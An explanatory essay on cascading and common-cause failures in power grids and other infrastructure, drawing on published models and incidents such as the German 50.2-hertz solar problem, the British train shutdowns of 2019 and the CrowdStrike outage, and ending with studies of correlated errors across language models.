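They measured safety as the chance that the grid still served at least half of its original demand. An earlier version of the paper, *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014), reports results for an initial failure of 5% of nodes. Full coupling was best in the ideal and intermediate versions of the model. When they ran Buldyrev's model on the same Polish network, no coupling was best, whatever the size of the initial failure.

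Coupling is dangerous if power stations and substations shut down when they lose communications, but helpful if they keep running without central control. Korkali and colleagues regard the assumption that they shut down as unrealistic, because engineers try to prevent it and nearly all grid control equipment has batteries. Evidence from the Italian blackout supports this view, at least for the first few hours.

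But their favourable result also follows partly from the assumptions. In the ideal and intermediate versions, a communication failure can at worst leave a node as it would have been without the link, so it is hardly surprising that adding such links helps. Communication nodes in the model also either work or fail completely. FirstEnergy's control system in Ohio failed only partly, which was in one respect worse than an obvious failure because its operators kept trusting it. The simulated control centre also finds the best response quickly, whereas the Swiss and Italian operators took 20 minutes to arrange a cut that was too small.

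More realistic models can also make coupling look more dangerous. Sturaro and colleagues criticised the one-to-one pairing in the Buldyrev model and built a more detailed model with separate power stations, transmission substations, local substations, control centres and relay points. In their model, a communication node can draw power from several substations and doesn't need to belong to a giant component. They found that simpler models severely underestimated the cascades, both on artificial networks and on the power and communication networks of Minnesota. However, their model assumes that a power node fails whenever it loses contact with all its control centres. Korkali and colleagues reject this assumption, so the two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest.

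Two neighbouring power grids don't usually need each other to function, but each can take some of the other's load. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, studied this kind of load sharing with a "sandpile" model. Grains of load fall on random nodes, and a node that exceeds its capacity sheds its grains onto its neighbours, which may then exceed theirs.

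A few connections between two networks made each one safer, because the other absorbed some of its excess load. When the share of nodes with a link to the other network rose from 0.05% to 7.5%, the chance of a cascade covering more than half of a given network fell by 70%. Beyond a certain point, more connections raised the chance again. Each added connection gave the neighbouring network another route for passing on its load. It also increased the total load the system could hold, so more load could spread in a large cascade.

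Brummitt and colleagues found that as networks added connections to reduce their own risk, the largest cascades across the combined system grew. Korkali and colleagues cite a similar result from another model, in which coupling two flow networks made it less likely that either failed alone but more likely that both failed together. In the sandpile model, the best amount of coupling may also differ between the two networks if one has more capacity or load than the other.

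Brummitt and colleagues also ran the model on maps of two real grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and only eight connections between them. The sandpile rule is a crude description of electricity, so the exact optimum is not a useful guide for planners. The trade-off itself is more believable. Italy's links to its neighbours normally let it share their reserves and import cheaper power, but in September 2003 a failure that began with a tree in Switzerland spread through them and blacked out Italy.

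### How often do failures loop back?

Case studies and simulations cannot show how common these loops are. In *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe*, Luiijf and colleagues (2009) examined a large database of serious infrastructure failures drawn from news reports. Failures spread from one sector to another fairly often, mostly from energy or telecommunications. They came back to affect the sector where they began far less often than models of the time assumed.

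News reports are biased in a way that probably hides some loops. A journalist can easily see that a blackout stopped the trains, but finding out whether a failed telephone exchange then delayed the repair of a substation takes an investigation, and most outages never get one. Even the large investigation into the North American blackout of 2003 could not settle how common loops were. Still, a loop strong enough to cause the collapse in Buldyrev's model would involve many rounds of failure in both networks, which investigators would find hard to miss completely.

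The timing of real failures also makes such a collapse less likely. The model leaves out time, so each failure takes effect before anything can intervene. In Italy the grid collapsed within minutes, and the telecommunications outage that left the control centre unable to monitor it began about three hours later, when it could only slow the recovery. A feedback loop between the networks could widen a blackout only if communications failed while much of the grid was still running and the power stations depended on them.

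Valdez and colleagues, several of whom work on interdependent networks, have replied to some of this. They accept Korkali and colleagues' main point that if the failure of control equipment never disables the grid, the equipment can only make the grid more robust. They add that when a communication failure does disable a power node, coupling makes the system more fragile in both the detailed model and their own. On this view, Buldyrev's model is still right about systems in which neither side can function without the other, and engineers protect real systems by avoiding such mutual dependence. Models with partial dependence already allow for batteries and local control, which reduce q.

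This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but we can learn little from the model about any particular country until someone measures q. Valdez and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of real data on coupled networks is a significant problem. The measurement would also have to account for time, since a substation with a six-hour battery becomes dependent only after the first six hours of a blackout.

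They also argue that failures of control systems have often played a crucial role in real blackouts. The 2003 blackout that began in Ohio is a good example, but the damage there ran in one direction, from the control system to the grid. A one-way dependence can be very destructive without failures passing back and forth between the networks. It can also disable many things at once. If a hundred substations rely on the same control software, a fault in it can affect all of them within seconds.

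## When does spreading the same failures over time prevent a cascade?

Suppose ten parallel lines share 700 units of power equally. Each carries 70 units and can carry at most 100. When a line fails, the remaining lines divide its load equally. Overload-based models of cascades often use this rule because, as *Overload-Based Cascades in Multiplex Flow Networks with Partial Functionality* (2026) explains, it captures long-range effects and keeps the calculation manageable.

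| Lines lost | Load on each remaining line |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70 |
| 1 | 77.8 |
| 2 | 87.5 |
| 3 | 100 |
| 4 | 116.7, so the other six fail |

Four lines that fail together therefore bring down all ten. If the same four fail a month apart, and crews repair each one before the next fails, no line carries more than 78 units and the cascade never starts. Spacing out the failures helps only because it leaves time for repairs. Without them, the fourth failure brings down the other six whether it comes a second or a year after the third.

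Operators can restore the margin by adjusting the grid, even before failed equipment is repaired. N-1-1 planning assumes they do this between the first loss and the second, but *High-performance computing enabled contingency analysis for modern power networks* (2025) warns that the second loss often comes before they have had time to react.

As in the earlier three-line example, timing matters only when each line's capacity is within a certain range, here at least 77.8 units but less than 116.7.

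### How many parts are down at once?

The average number of parts down at any moment equals the failure rate multiplied by the recovery time. Suppose the ten lines have one failure a week between them. On average, one-seventh of a line is down if each repair takes a day, and one line is down if each takes a week.

Both averages are well below four, but random failures sometimes bunch together. Suppose failures are independent and repair times follow an exponential distribution. On average, it takes about 48 years before four lines are down together if repairs average one day, but only about 24 weeks if they average one week. Repairs that are seven times slower bring the collapse about a hundred times sooner because a collapse requires several outages to overlap.

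Shared causes make failures bunch together more often. In *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages*, Clarfeld, Hines and colleagues (2019) gave every line in two grid models the same chance of failing, then made the failures of nearby lines correlated. For each combination of two or three lines, they calculated the risk as the chance of losing them together times the size of the resulting blackout.

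Correlation between line failures multiplied the total risk by 1.5 to 5.8 in a model of the Polish grid and by 1.3 to about 4.5 in a model of the western United States, even though no line failed more often. The correlations were fairly weak, with a coefficient of at most 0.15 even for lines in the same place.

Correlation also raised triple failures' share of the risk, from less than 1% to about 9% in the Polish model and from 3–5% to 16–24% in the western one. However, Clarfeld and colleagues chose the correlation levels themselves and had to invent locations for the Polish lines. Their results are good evidence that bunching raises the risk, but weaker evidence of how much it raises the risk on a real grid.

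### The same 400 failures in two coupled networks

The same arithmetic applies to the coupled networks of the previous section. If two networks have 1,000 pairs of interdependent nodes, one from each network, and an average of four links per node, both collapse once about 386 pairs (39%) have failed. Thus 400 simultaneous failures destroy both.

Now spread the 400 failures evenly over 100 days, at four a day. If each repair takes one day, only four pairs are down at a time. Slower repairs have these effects:

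| Repair time | Failed pairs awaiting repair | Pairs still working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 | 95% |
| 10 days | 40 | 91% |
| 25 days | 100 | 84% |
| 50 days | 200 | 71% |
| 75 days | 300 | 56% |
| 95 days | 380 | 37% |
| 97 days | 388 | 0% |
| No repair | 400 | 0% |

The last column comes from the formula for coupled networks. With no failures, the formula gives about 4% of the pairs outside the giant component, so the four failures in the first row add almost nothing to that share.

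The critical repair time is the number of losses that causes a collapse divided by the failure rate. Here it is 386 losses divided by four losses a day, or about 97 days. With 800 failures over the same 100 days, it would be about 48 days. In networks this small, the figure would vary a little.

This calculation assumes that repairing a failed pair also restores any pairs its failure cut off. Danziger and Barabási (2022), in *Recovery coupling in multilayer networks*, say this is typical of infrastructure. For example, when a crew repairs a fallen power line, the homes beyond it get their power back without separate repairs. The assumption is less likely to hold after a collapse, when the systems that crews rely on may also be down.

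Without repair, the pace of the failures makes almost no difference in these networks either. In *Enhancing resilience of interdependent networks by healing*, Stippinger and Kertész (2013) removed nodes one at a time from two coupled square grids and let each cascade finish before removing the next node. The networks collapsed after random attacks on about 31% of the nodes, close to the threshold when all the attacks happened at once. The two thresholds can differ slightly because some simultaneous attacks hit nodes that the cascade would have disabled anyway.

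They then added a form of recovery they call healing. Whenever a node failed, each pair of its surviving neighbours had a fixed chance of forming a new link. A 5% chance allowed the networks to survive attacks on about another 3% of the nodes. When the chance was above about 35%, the networks shrank smoothly to nothing instead of collapsing suddenly.

A rough calculation explains the 35%. When a node in a square grid fails, each of its four neighbours loses a link. A new link between two neighbours replaces one lost link for each, so two new links make up for all four losses. Four neighbours form six possible pairs, so each pair needs about a one-in-three chance of linking.

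This type of healing suits an economy, where firms can find new suppliers, better than a power grid. Stippinger and Kertész point out that failures spread through infrastructure too quickly for anyone to install new equipment during a cascade. Their model also allows new links to span any distance, which is unrealistic for power lines.

### When does timing make no difference?

Timing has no effect on the expected damage if failures do not draw on a shared margin. In a branching process, for example, the expected total is proportional to the number of initial failures as long as the propagation rate, λ, is below 1. If λ is 0.5, a hundred initial failures lead to an average of 200 in total, whether the initial failures happen on one day or over a year.

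This result holds only if λ stays the same however many parts are already down. The ten parallel lines don't meet this condition, because the first three failures cause no others and the fourth causes six. When failures use up a shared margin, each one raises λ, so several at once can push it above 1. If the system recovers between the same failures, λ stays low. A shrinking margin may partly explain why λ rose during the real cascades that Dobson and Carreras studied.

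On a large grid, most combinations of failures share too little margin to matter. In the Polish model, only 540 of about 4.2 million possible pairs of lines caused a blackout of at least 5% of demand. For nearly all the other pairs, losing both lines in the same second caused at most a local problem. But Clarfeld and colleagues found that the harmful pairs were much closer together than the harmless ones. Storms and fires tend to hit neighbouring lines, so they are more likely than random failures to cause a harmful combination.

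Otherwise unrelated parts can share repair crews. Suppose four parts fail each day and crews can repair ten. If another 100 fail at once, the crews need about 17 days to clear the backlog, because it shrinks by only six parts a day. If the extra 100 failures are spread over 100 days, the total rises to five a day and the crews can keep up. The burst keeps more parts out of service for longer, even if none of the failures caused another.

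### When a burst slows down its own repair

Assuming a fixed recovery time is reasonable on ordinary days but not during a disaster. *How long is a resilience event in a transmission system?* (2022) reports that repairs on high-voltage grids slow sharply as an event goes on and usually continue long after the last outage. On local networks, *Extracting resilience metrics from distribution utility data* (2020) reports that outages and repairs overlap for most of the event. Much of the damage to a high-voltage grid can therefore build up before crews have made many repairs. Multiplying the failure rate by the usual recovery time would then underestimate how many lines are down.

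Danziger and Barabási studied this slowdown with a simple equation for the share of nodes that are down, *f*. If working nodes fail at a rate *d* and failed nodes recover at a rate *r*, the share settles at:

f = d / (d + r)

If 0.4% of the working nodes fail each day and repairs take a day on average, *f* is about 0.4%, which matches the four pairs in 1,000 above. The equation also predicts that the number of repairs in a given period will rise in proportion to the number of outages.

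They tested this on more than five million power outages across the United States in 2019, using data collected from utilities' live outage maps. The prediction held about 95% of the time for most utilities, but during large disruptions crews completed fewer repairs than predicted. One windstorm in the northern Midwest that July caused over 55,000 outages and left customers without power for a combined total of more than 60 million hours.

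A shortage of crews could explain the shortfall, but so could damage to the roads and telephone networks that crews need. To distinguish the two, Danziger and Barabási examined Tropical Storm Imelda, which flooded parts of the Houston area in September 2019. More than 30 kilometres from the flooded roads, crews repaired over 95% of outages within ten hours. Within five kilometres, 40% of outages lasted more than ten hours. A shortage of crews should have slowed repairs across the whole area, so Danziger and Barabási concluded that the flooded roads were the main cause.

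The comparison is more convincing about where repairs slowed than about why, because floods may also have damaged electrical equipment more severely near the flooded roads, which would have delayed repairs even if crews could reach it. Still, there is other evidence that repair depends on several systems at once. Danziger and Barabási cite a study that counted at least 85 cases after Hurricane Sandy in which damage to one system delayed the recovery of another. Some flooded roads had drainage pumps that needed electricity, and repair crews needed those roads to restore it.

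### Can a system get stuck after a burst?

If damage slows repair enough, a system may never recover by itself. Danziger and Barabási modelled two networks that need each other for repairs. The repair rate for a node is:

repair rate = r × (1 − α(1 − y))

Here *y* is the share of the nearby support network that works, and α measures how much repairs depend on that network. If α is 0, repairs continue at the normal rate whatever the state of the support network, and if α is 1, they stop when the nearby part of it is completely down.

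When α is 1, the networks recover from small losses but not from very large ones. After a large enough loss, too little of either network remains to support repairs to the other. Ordinary failures continue, and eventually every node is down. Danziger and Barabási call this a "catch 22", and found that it can persist even when the normal repair rate is high. The catch 22 is more likely when the initial damage hits both networks together. A burst of failures can therefore have a permanent effect even if the same failures, spread over time, would have caused only temporary outages.

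They found that α = 1 reproduced the shape of the slowdown in the outage data, and that lower values did not. But the permanent standstill depends on repairs stopping completely, and in the equation any α below 1 allows some repairs even when the other network is completely down. Real crews can also bring in fuel, radios and help from places that still have power. The evidence for slower repair after a large disaster is much stronger than the evidence that a whole region could become permanently stuck.

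A network can also get stuck when repair times are fixed. *Multiple Tipping Points and Optimal Repairing in Interacting Networks* (Majdandzic, Braunstein and colleagues, 2015) models two networks in which some nodes break down by themselves and take a long time to repair, while others stop working because they lack support and recover soon after it returns. In the main example, each node has 16 neighbours in its own network and one partner in the other. A node has a 60% chance of being down if at least half of its neighbours are down, and a 15% chance if its partner is down.

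When 16% of the nodes in each network have broken down, the model has four stable outcomes. Both networks can work well, both can work badly, or either one can work well while the other does not. Solving the equations gives about 81% of nodes working when both networks do well and 32% when both do badly. The networks' history determines which outcome they are in.

According to the equations, if the broken share rises equally in both networks, they drop from the good outcome to the bad one at about 24%, and they return only when the share falls to about 9%. A burst that raised it from 16% to 30% would therefore cause a collapse, and the networks would stay collapsed after repairs had brought it back to 16%. If the same extra breakdowns were spread over many repair times, the broken share would stay close to 16% and the networks would keep working.

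Small networks can switch between the outcomes without an unusual burst of failures. In simulations with 100 nodes in each network, random variation in the number of failures was enough to cause the switch. Valdez and colleagues describe similar switching in a single network, which sometimes recovers spontaneously after a collapse. Large networks have smaller relative variation, so they are more likely to need deliberate repairs. For two badly damaged networks, Majdandzic and colleagues found that the plan with the fewest repairs often concentrates them on one network, and that the order of the repairs does not affect how many are necessary.

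Their real-world evidence is the price of insurance against default by 26 governments in Europe and Latin America. They found that each region tended to switch between periods when most prices were rising and periods when few were. The pattern resembles the model's, but it reflects investors' fears about governments and is weak evidence of how pumps or power stations would behave.

Repairs made during a cascade can sometimes stop it. In *Recovery of Interdependent Networks*, Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues (2016) added repairs to the model of Buldyrev and colleagues. At each stage of the cascade, failed pairs next to the giant component in both networks had a fixed chance of repair. The networks recovered completely if that chance was above a critical value and collapsed completely if it was below. In some cases they recovered after an initial loss of 60% of the nodes in one network. After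 a large enough initial loss, however, they collapsed even if every eligible pair was repaired.

The speed of these repairs is the model's least realistic feature. In the model, crews make repairs between stages of the cascade, but most of the lines in the 2003 North American blackout disconnected within minutes. The result is more relevant to slow failures, such as a series of fuel shortages, where each stage takes days and leaves time to restore supplies before the next.

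### When failures in sequence do more damage

In some simulations, spreading the same failures over time does more damage, contrary to what the ten-line example suggests. *The sequential attack against power grid networks* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2014) compared losing the same lines at once with losing them one after another on a small standard test grid. In one case, losing two lines in sequence cut off 80% of the power, while losing both at once cut off less than 10%. Sequential failures were also statistically more damaging overall.

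An extra failure can relieve an overload as well as cause one. Suppose a region sends 120 units of power to a city over two lines, 60 on each, and each line can carry 100. If one line fails, the other has to carry 120 and fails too, so the city loses all 120 units. But if a 60-unit power station in the region fails at the same moment as the first line, the second line still carries only 60 and survives, so the city loses 60 units. If the power station fails a minute later, the second line has already failed and the city loses all 120.

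*Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2014) proves that this effect can be extreme. A grid can be built in which losing one line leaves every customer without power, but losing that line and certain others at the same time leaves everyone supplied. In *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, Motter proposes using the same effect as a defence. In his simulations, shutting down a few more parts straight after the first failure made the cascade much smaller.

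The order of failures matters in these models because power or traffic shifts after each loss. Valdez and colleagues point out that order doesn't matter in models based only on connections, where the same set of removals always leaves the same network. This also explains why one-by-one removal barely changed the collapse threshold in the coupled grids without healing.

These results are consistent with the view that recovery between failures helps prevent cascades. In the city example, a minute's delay makes things worse because the first failure starts a cascade that nobody can stop in time. Under the N-1 rule, operators must not run a grid in a state where one failure can start a cascade. The delay would have helped if operators had had enough reserve in the city and used it before the power station failed. If the grid needs half an hour to restore its margin, two failures a minute apart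 are effectively simultaneous, so the example compares two cases without recovery.

In a follow-up, *Resilience analysis of power grids under the sequential attack* (2014), Zhu and colleagues simulated failures on three test grids. They found many combinations of substations that caused large blackouts when they failed in sequence, but that tests of simultaneous removal had missed. To learn whether a grid can survive several failures within one recovery time, a planner therefore has to test different orders and delays as well as simultaneous failures.

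## What makes thousands of machines fail at the same moment?

Time to recover between failures helps only if the failures are spread out, and copies of one design may all fail together. Identical parts usually wear out at different times because of chance and differences in use. But a design mistake is present in every copy from the start, and can stay harmless for years until some condition exposes it. If that condition reaches every copy at once, they all fail together.

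Suppose a company owns 1,000 copies of a machine and needs 970 of them. Each copy fails on 1% of days and works again the next day. If the failures are independent, about ten copies fail each day, with a standard deviation of about three, and the company runs short about once in 40,000 years. If the failures are fully correlated, the average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 copies fail together about once every 100 days and none fail on the other days.

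Testing one machine can't show whether the machines fail independently or together, because each fails three or four times a year either way. Testing all 1,000 for a month could mislead the company. Independent machines would produce about 300 failures, while fully correlated ones would have a 74% chance of producing none, so the more dangerous machines would probably appear more reliable.

### The beta-factor model

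Most groups of machines fall between these extremes. Reliability engineers often describe them with the beta-factor model, which divides each machine's failures into two kinds. A fraction β comes from shared causes that disable every copy at once, and the rest are independent. If each copy fails on a fraction p of days, the chance that all n copies fail on the same day is roughly:

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

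For the 1,000 machines, the model gives these results:

| β | Average failures on a day with no shared failure | How often all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Practically never |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | Every 27 years |
| 0.1 | 9 | Every 2.7 years |
| 0.5 | 5 | Every 200 days |
| 1 | 0 | Every 100 days |

Even a small β makes backups much less useful. Two machines would both fail on one day in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but with β at 0.1 they both fail on about one day in 925. Adding a third machine would reduce the risk of all three failing to one day in a million if failures were independent, but only to about one day in 1,000 with β at 0.1. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from shared causes, which a third copy of the same design does not prevent.

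The model is crude because a real shared cause often disables only some of the copies. Estimating β is a bigger problem. Engineers can use data on past failures, but the data don't reflect design mistakes that have not yet caused a failure.

### German solar panels and the 50.2-hertz rule

Until 2011, German rules required solar systems on local networks to disconnect when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. The rule was reasonable for a single system. Like the protection on Britain's small generators, it was meant to stop panels from running while cut off from the main grid. Switching off some panels also helps lower a high frequency.

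The problem was the number of systems that would switch off together. Frequency is almost the same everywhere on the continental grid, so they would all reach the limit within moments of each other. *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), by FNN, the German technical forum for power networks, counted about 315,000 systems that needed new settings. They averaged only about 29 kilowatts each, but their combined capacity was about 9,000 megawatts, three times continental Europe's fast reserve.

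ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014) simulated what could happen on a sunny day with low demand. The frequency starts slightly high, at 50.1 hertz, and the grid suddenly loses 2,000 megawatts of demand, as it could if the cable exporting power from France to Britain failed. The simulation assumed that Germany and Italy had already finished their planned repairs, but many small generators still disconnected:

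| Frequency reached, hertz | Generation that disconnects, megawatts |
|---|---|
| 50.2 | 6,253 |
| 49.8 | 142 |
| 49.7 | 233 |
| 49.6 | 342 |
| 49.5 | 5,288 |
| 49.0 | Load shedding begins |

The loss of generation at 50.2 hertz turns a surplus of about 2,000 megawatts into a shortage of more than 4,000. The frequency then falls to the lower limits of other small generators, which disconnect and deepen the shortage. The loss at 50.2 hertz is a common-cause failure, while the losses below 50 hertz are a cascade, because they would not have happened without the first one. In this simulation, load shedding prevents a collapse. However, ENTSO-E concluded that before the repairs, the first stage of load shedding would not have been enough to prevent one when solar and wind output was high.

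The size of the first loss determines whether the cascade starts. When ENTSO-E limited that loss to 4,500 megawatts, the frequency levelled off just above 49.7 hertz and no load had to be shed. A loss of that size leaves a shortage of roughly 2,500 megawatts, which the fast reserve of 3,000 megawatts can cover.

Engineers found the problem before it caused a blackout, but there was a real risk of one. Around midday on 4 May 2012, the frequency reached about 50.1 hertz in normal operation. Two months later, a loss of 2,000 megawatts of demand raised it by 0.08 hertz. If the two events had coincided, the frequency would have reached about 50.18 hertz.

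But ENTSO-E's scenario is a worst case. Döring, Beier and colleagues (2018) point out in *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen*, a study for the German economy ministry, that demand is usually lowest at night, when solar panels produce nothing. Their criticism is fair and means the grid was in danger less often, but the cascade was still possible.

The repair took years because technicians had to visit most of the sites. FNN expected the work to take about three years, at 8,500 to 11,000 systems a month, and to cost €65 million to €175 million for the solar systems. The programme began in 2012 and grew to cover about 500,000 solar systems, including some on higher-voltage networks with a different limit. The work on the 50.2-hertz systems was complete by the end of 2018. Clean Energy Wire reports that new solar systems reduce their output gradually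 as the frequency rises.

Some of the risk remained. Döring and colleagues estimated that German systems producing a total of between 2,650 and 3,350 megawatts could still disconnect at the same time, close to Germany's 3,160-megawatt share of the European limit. France, Belgium and the Czech Republic preferred to wait for owners to replace their old equipment.

### The Blue Cut fire in California

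On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire burned beneath major power lines in southern California and caused 15 short circuits. Protective equipment cleared each one normally. But after the short circuit at 11:45, which lasted about 42 milliseconds, solar plants across a wide area cut their output by 1,178 megawatts, even though none had lost its connection to the grid.

About 700 megawatts of the loss came from inverters that miscalculated the grid's frequency, according to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into alternating current, which requires tracking the grid's frequency. These inverters calculated a frequency below 57 hertz and disconnected, although the true frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz, close to the normal 60.

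A short circuit can suddenly shift the timing of the voltage wave. At 60 hertz, each wave lasts 16.7 milliseconds. If a short circuit delays the end of one wave by a single millisecond, a device that times only that wave calculates a frequency of 56.6 hertz. A longer measurement would average out the error, but the inverters were set to disconnect within 10 milliseconds, less than the length of one wave.

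The short delay came from a misunderstanding of a NERC standard. Its table listed "instantaneous trip" for frequencies of 57 hertz or lower, so many manufacturers believed their inverters had to disconnect immediately. According to NERC's report, generators may disconnect in this range to protect themselves, and the report recommends reviewing the wording. Different companies can therefore build the same weakness into their products without sharing parts or software, although in this case the manufacturers' tests found the false reading in one inverter model.

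About 450 megawatts more were lost when inverters briefly stopped supplying current because the voltage had fallen below 90% of normal. Most inverters then in service were set to do this. The inverters that had paused returned to their previous output over about two minutes, whereas those that had disconnected waited about five minutes before restarting.

The event was a common-cause failure that did not cascade. The frequency fell by only 0.13 hertz, too little to trip other generators or start load shedding. Britain's grid lost almost the same amount of generation in the first second of its 2019 disturbance, and that loss set off a cascade. The western North American grid is much larger, so it had more generation to slow the fall in frequency and make up for the loss.

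That margin depends on how many inverters respond together. NERC's task force simulated a future with more solar power and found that one short circuit could lower the voltage at about 7,200 megawatts of inverters. In those simulations, the grid could avoid load shedding if the inverters restored their output within five seconds.

The manufacturer and California's grid operator agreed on a simple fix for the false readings, which was to have inverters wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency. The inverters' response to low voltage was harder to change, and one manufacturer said that about 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or possibly replacement.

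Once they knew what to look for, the local utility and the grid operator identified eleven such losses by May 2017, including four on the day of the Blue Cut fire. NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) covers a loss of about 900 megawatts caused by another fire in October 2017. WECC, the organisation that oversees reliability on the western grid, describes four more losses from 2024 in *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*. The largest removed 1,046 megawatts of solar and wind power across 28 units.

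### The British trains of 9 August 2019

When Britain's grid lost several generators on 9 August 2019, its frequency stayed below 49 hertz for about 33 seconds. Nearly all electric railway lines kept their power, and most trains kept running. But 29 trains of two related types shut down within 200 milliseconds, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020). Drivers restarted seven of them, but the other 22 needed a technician with a laptop to restart them.

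Siemens, the manufacturer, had programmed the trains to disconnect their motors below 49 hertz. The relevant European standard sets a lower limit of 47 hertz for the power supply, but a note in it allows trains to disconnect below 49. The trains' own specification, however, required them to keep running for short periods at frequencies down to 48.5 hertz, according to the train operator's review in National Grid ESO's *Appendices to the Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019). The frequency that day never fell below 48.8 hertz, so trains that met the specification would have kept running.

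Siemens was also partway through a software update. With the older version, a driver could clear any shutdown by restarting the train's electronics, which took about ten minutes. Siemens considered this unsafe because a driver might unknowingly restore power to damaged equipment and start a fire. The new version required a technician to clear the most serious faults. Siemens included low supply frequency among these, which it later accepted was a mistake. If the update had already reached every train, all 29 would have needed a technician.

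The regulator's explanation applies beyond trains. Most of the faults on the list, such as damaged equipment, affect one train at a time, and sending a technician to one train is a reasonable precaution. But a fall in frequency affects every train at once, and all trains with the same software respond in the same way. The designers appear to have considered how each train should respond, but not what would happen if the whole fleet responded at once.

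The operator had only 17 or 18 technicians available at first, and some of the trains were hard to reach. In its early review, the operator reported higher totals than the regulator did, with about 60 units shut down and about 30 of them needing a technician. The regulator's figures came four months later and are probably more accurate, though one passage of its report also gives the number of trains needing a technician as 30.

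The shutdowns were a common-cause failure, but they started a cascade on the railway. Stranded trains blocked the tracks, and working trains could not get past. The disruption cancelled 371 services and partly cancelled another 220. Bialek (2019) notes that St Pancras and King's Cross stations in London closed for several hours on a Friday evening. Rail delays continued into Sunday, long after the power cuts had ended, according to the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020).

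The slow recovery caused much of the disruption. If all the drivers had been able to restart their trains in ten minutes, far fewer services would have been stuck behind them. The cascade did not spread back to the grid, because a stopped train uses less power, which helps when generation is short. Siemens prepared a patch that lets the trains restart themselves once the frequency rises above 49.5 hertz.

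### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

In the first three cases, the shared trigger was a disturbance on the power grid, but in July 2024 it was a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike protects its customers' computers with a program called a sensor, and sends it frequent updates about new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) dates the faulty update to 04:09 UTC on 19 July. The update crashed millions of Windows computers around the world, according to The Hacker News (2024).

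CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) explains that the sensor expected 20 input fields but the update supplied 21. The mismatch made the sensor read memory outside its intended range, which crashed the whole computer. The update was for a feature CrowdStrike had introduced in February, and earlier updates to that feature had worked as expected, so an estimate of β based on those months would not have reflected the danger.

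Many of the computers crashed again each time they restarted, so staff had to repair them one by one. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% as many Windows sensors were online as before, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was nearly complete by then. This figure counts computers, so it doesn't measure how long flights or medical care were disrupted.

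This was purely a common-cause failure among the computers, since none of them crashed another. The harm then spread to services that relied on them, including airlines, banks and healthcare, as Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* reports. That was a cascade in the broad sense of the term. How far the harm spread in each organisation depended on whether staff could work without the computers until someone repaired them. Spare computers could help only if they had not received the same update.

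## How often do AI systems fail together?

A company runs many copies of the same language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, so a flaw in the model is in every copy. Different models can also fail together because they were trained on similar data, run on the same provider's computers, or receive the same misleading input or faulty update. Adding a second model protects against a flaw that only the first one has, but not against a false document given to both.

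### Different models, same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures, for each pair of models, how often both chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. The data come from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. Each records the answers many models gave to the same multiple-choice questions.

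| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models can share more errors than random guessing would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used a stricter baseline that accounts for how often other models choose each wrong answer. It tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors averaged about 0.14, a modest excess. The measure also counts questions that only one model of a pair got wrong, so it is not directly comparable with Kim's. Raw agreement matters more to someone relying on several models at once, because a tempting wrong answer makes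 them fail together whether or not they are unusually alike.

There is a similar dispute over open-ended prompts. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that more than 70 models often gave very similar responses to them. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that the earlier paper used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline, and that much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Some similarity remained under their stricter comparison.

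Shared errors make voting less useful. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question about Colombian law incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

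Buying models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In Kim's data, after accounting for accuracy and other factors, two models from the same company agreed on errors only about 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies on one leaderboard, and 2 points more often on the other. More accurate models agreed more, even across companies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in simulated trading decisions by seven models. The more capable two models were, the more similar their trades, after allowing for each model's response to mispricing, and sharing a company made no significant difference.

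Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three more recent models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together. At that level, when one model is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent.

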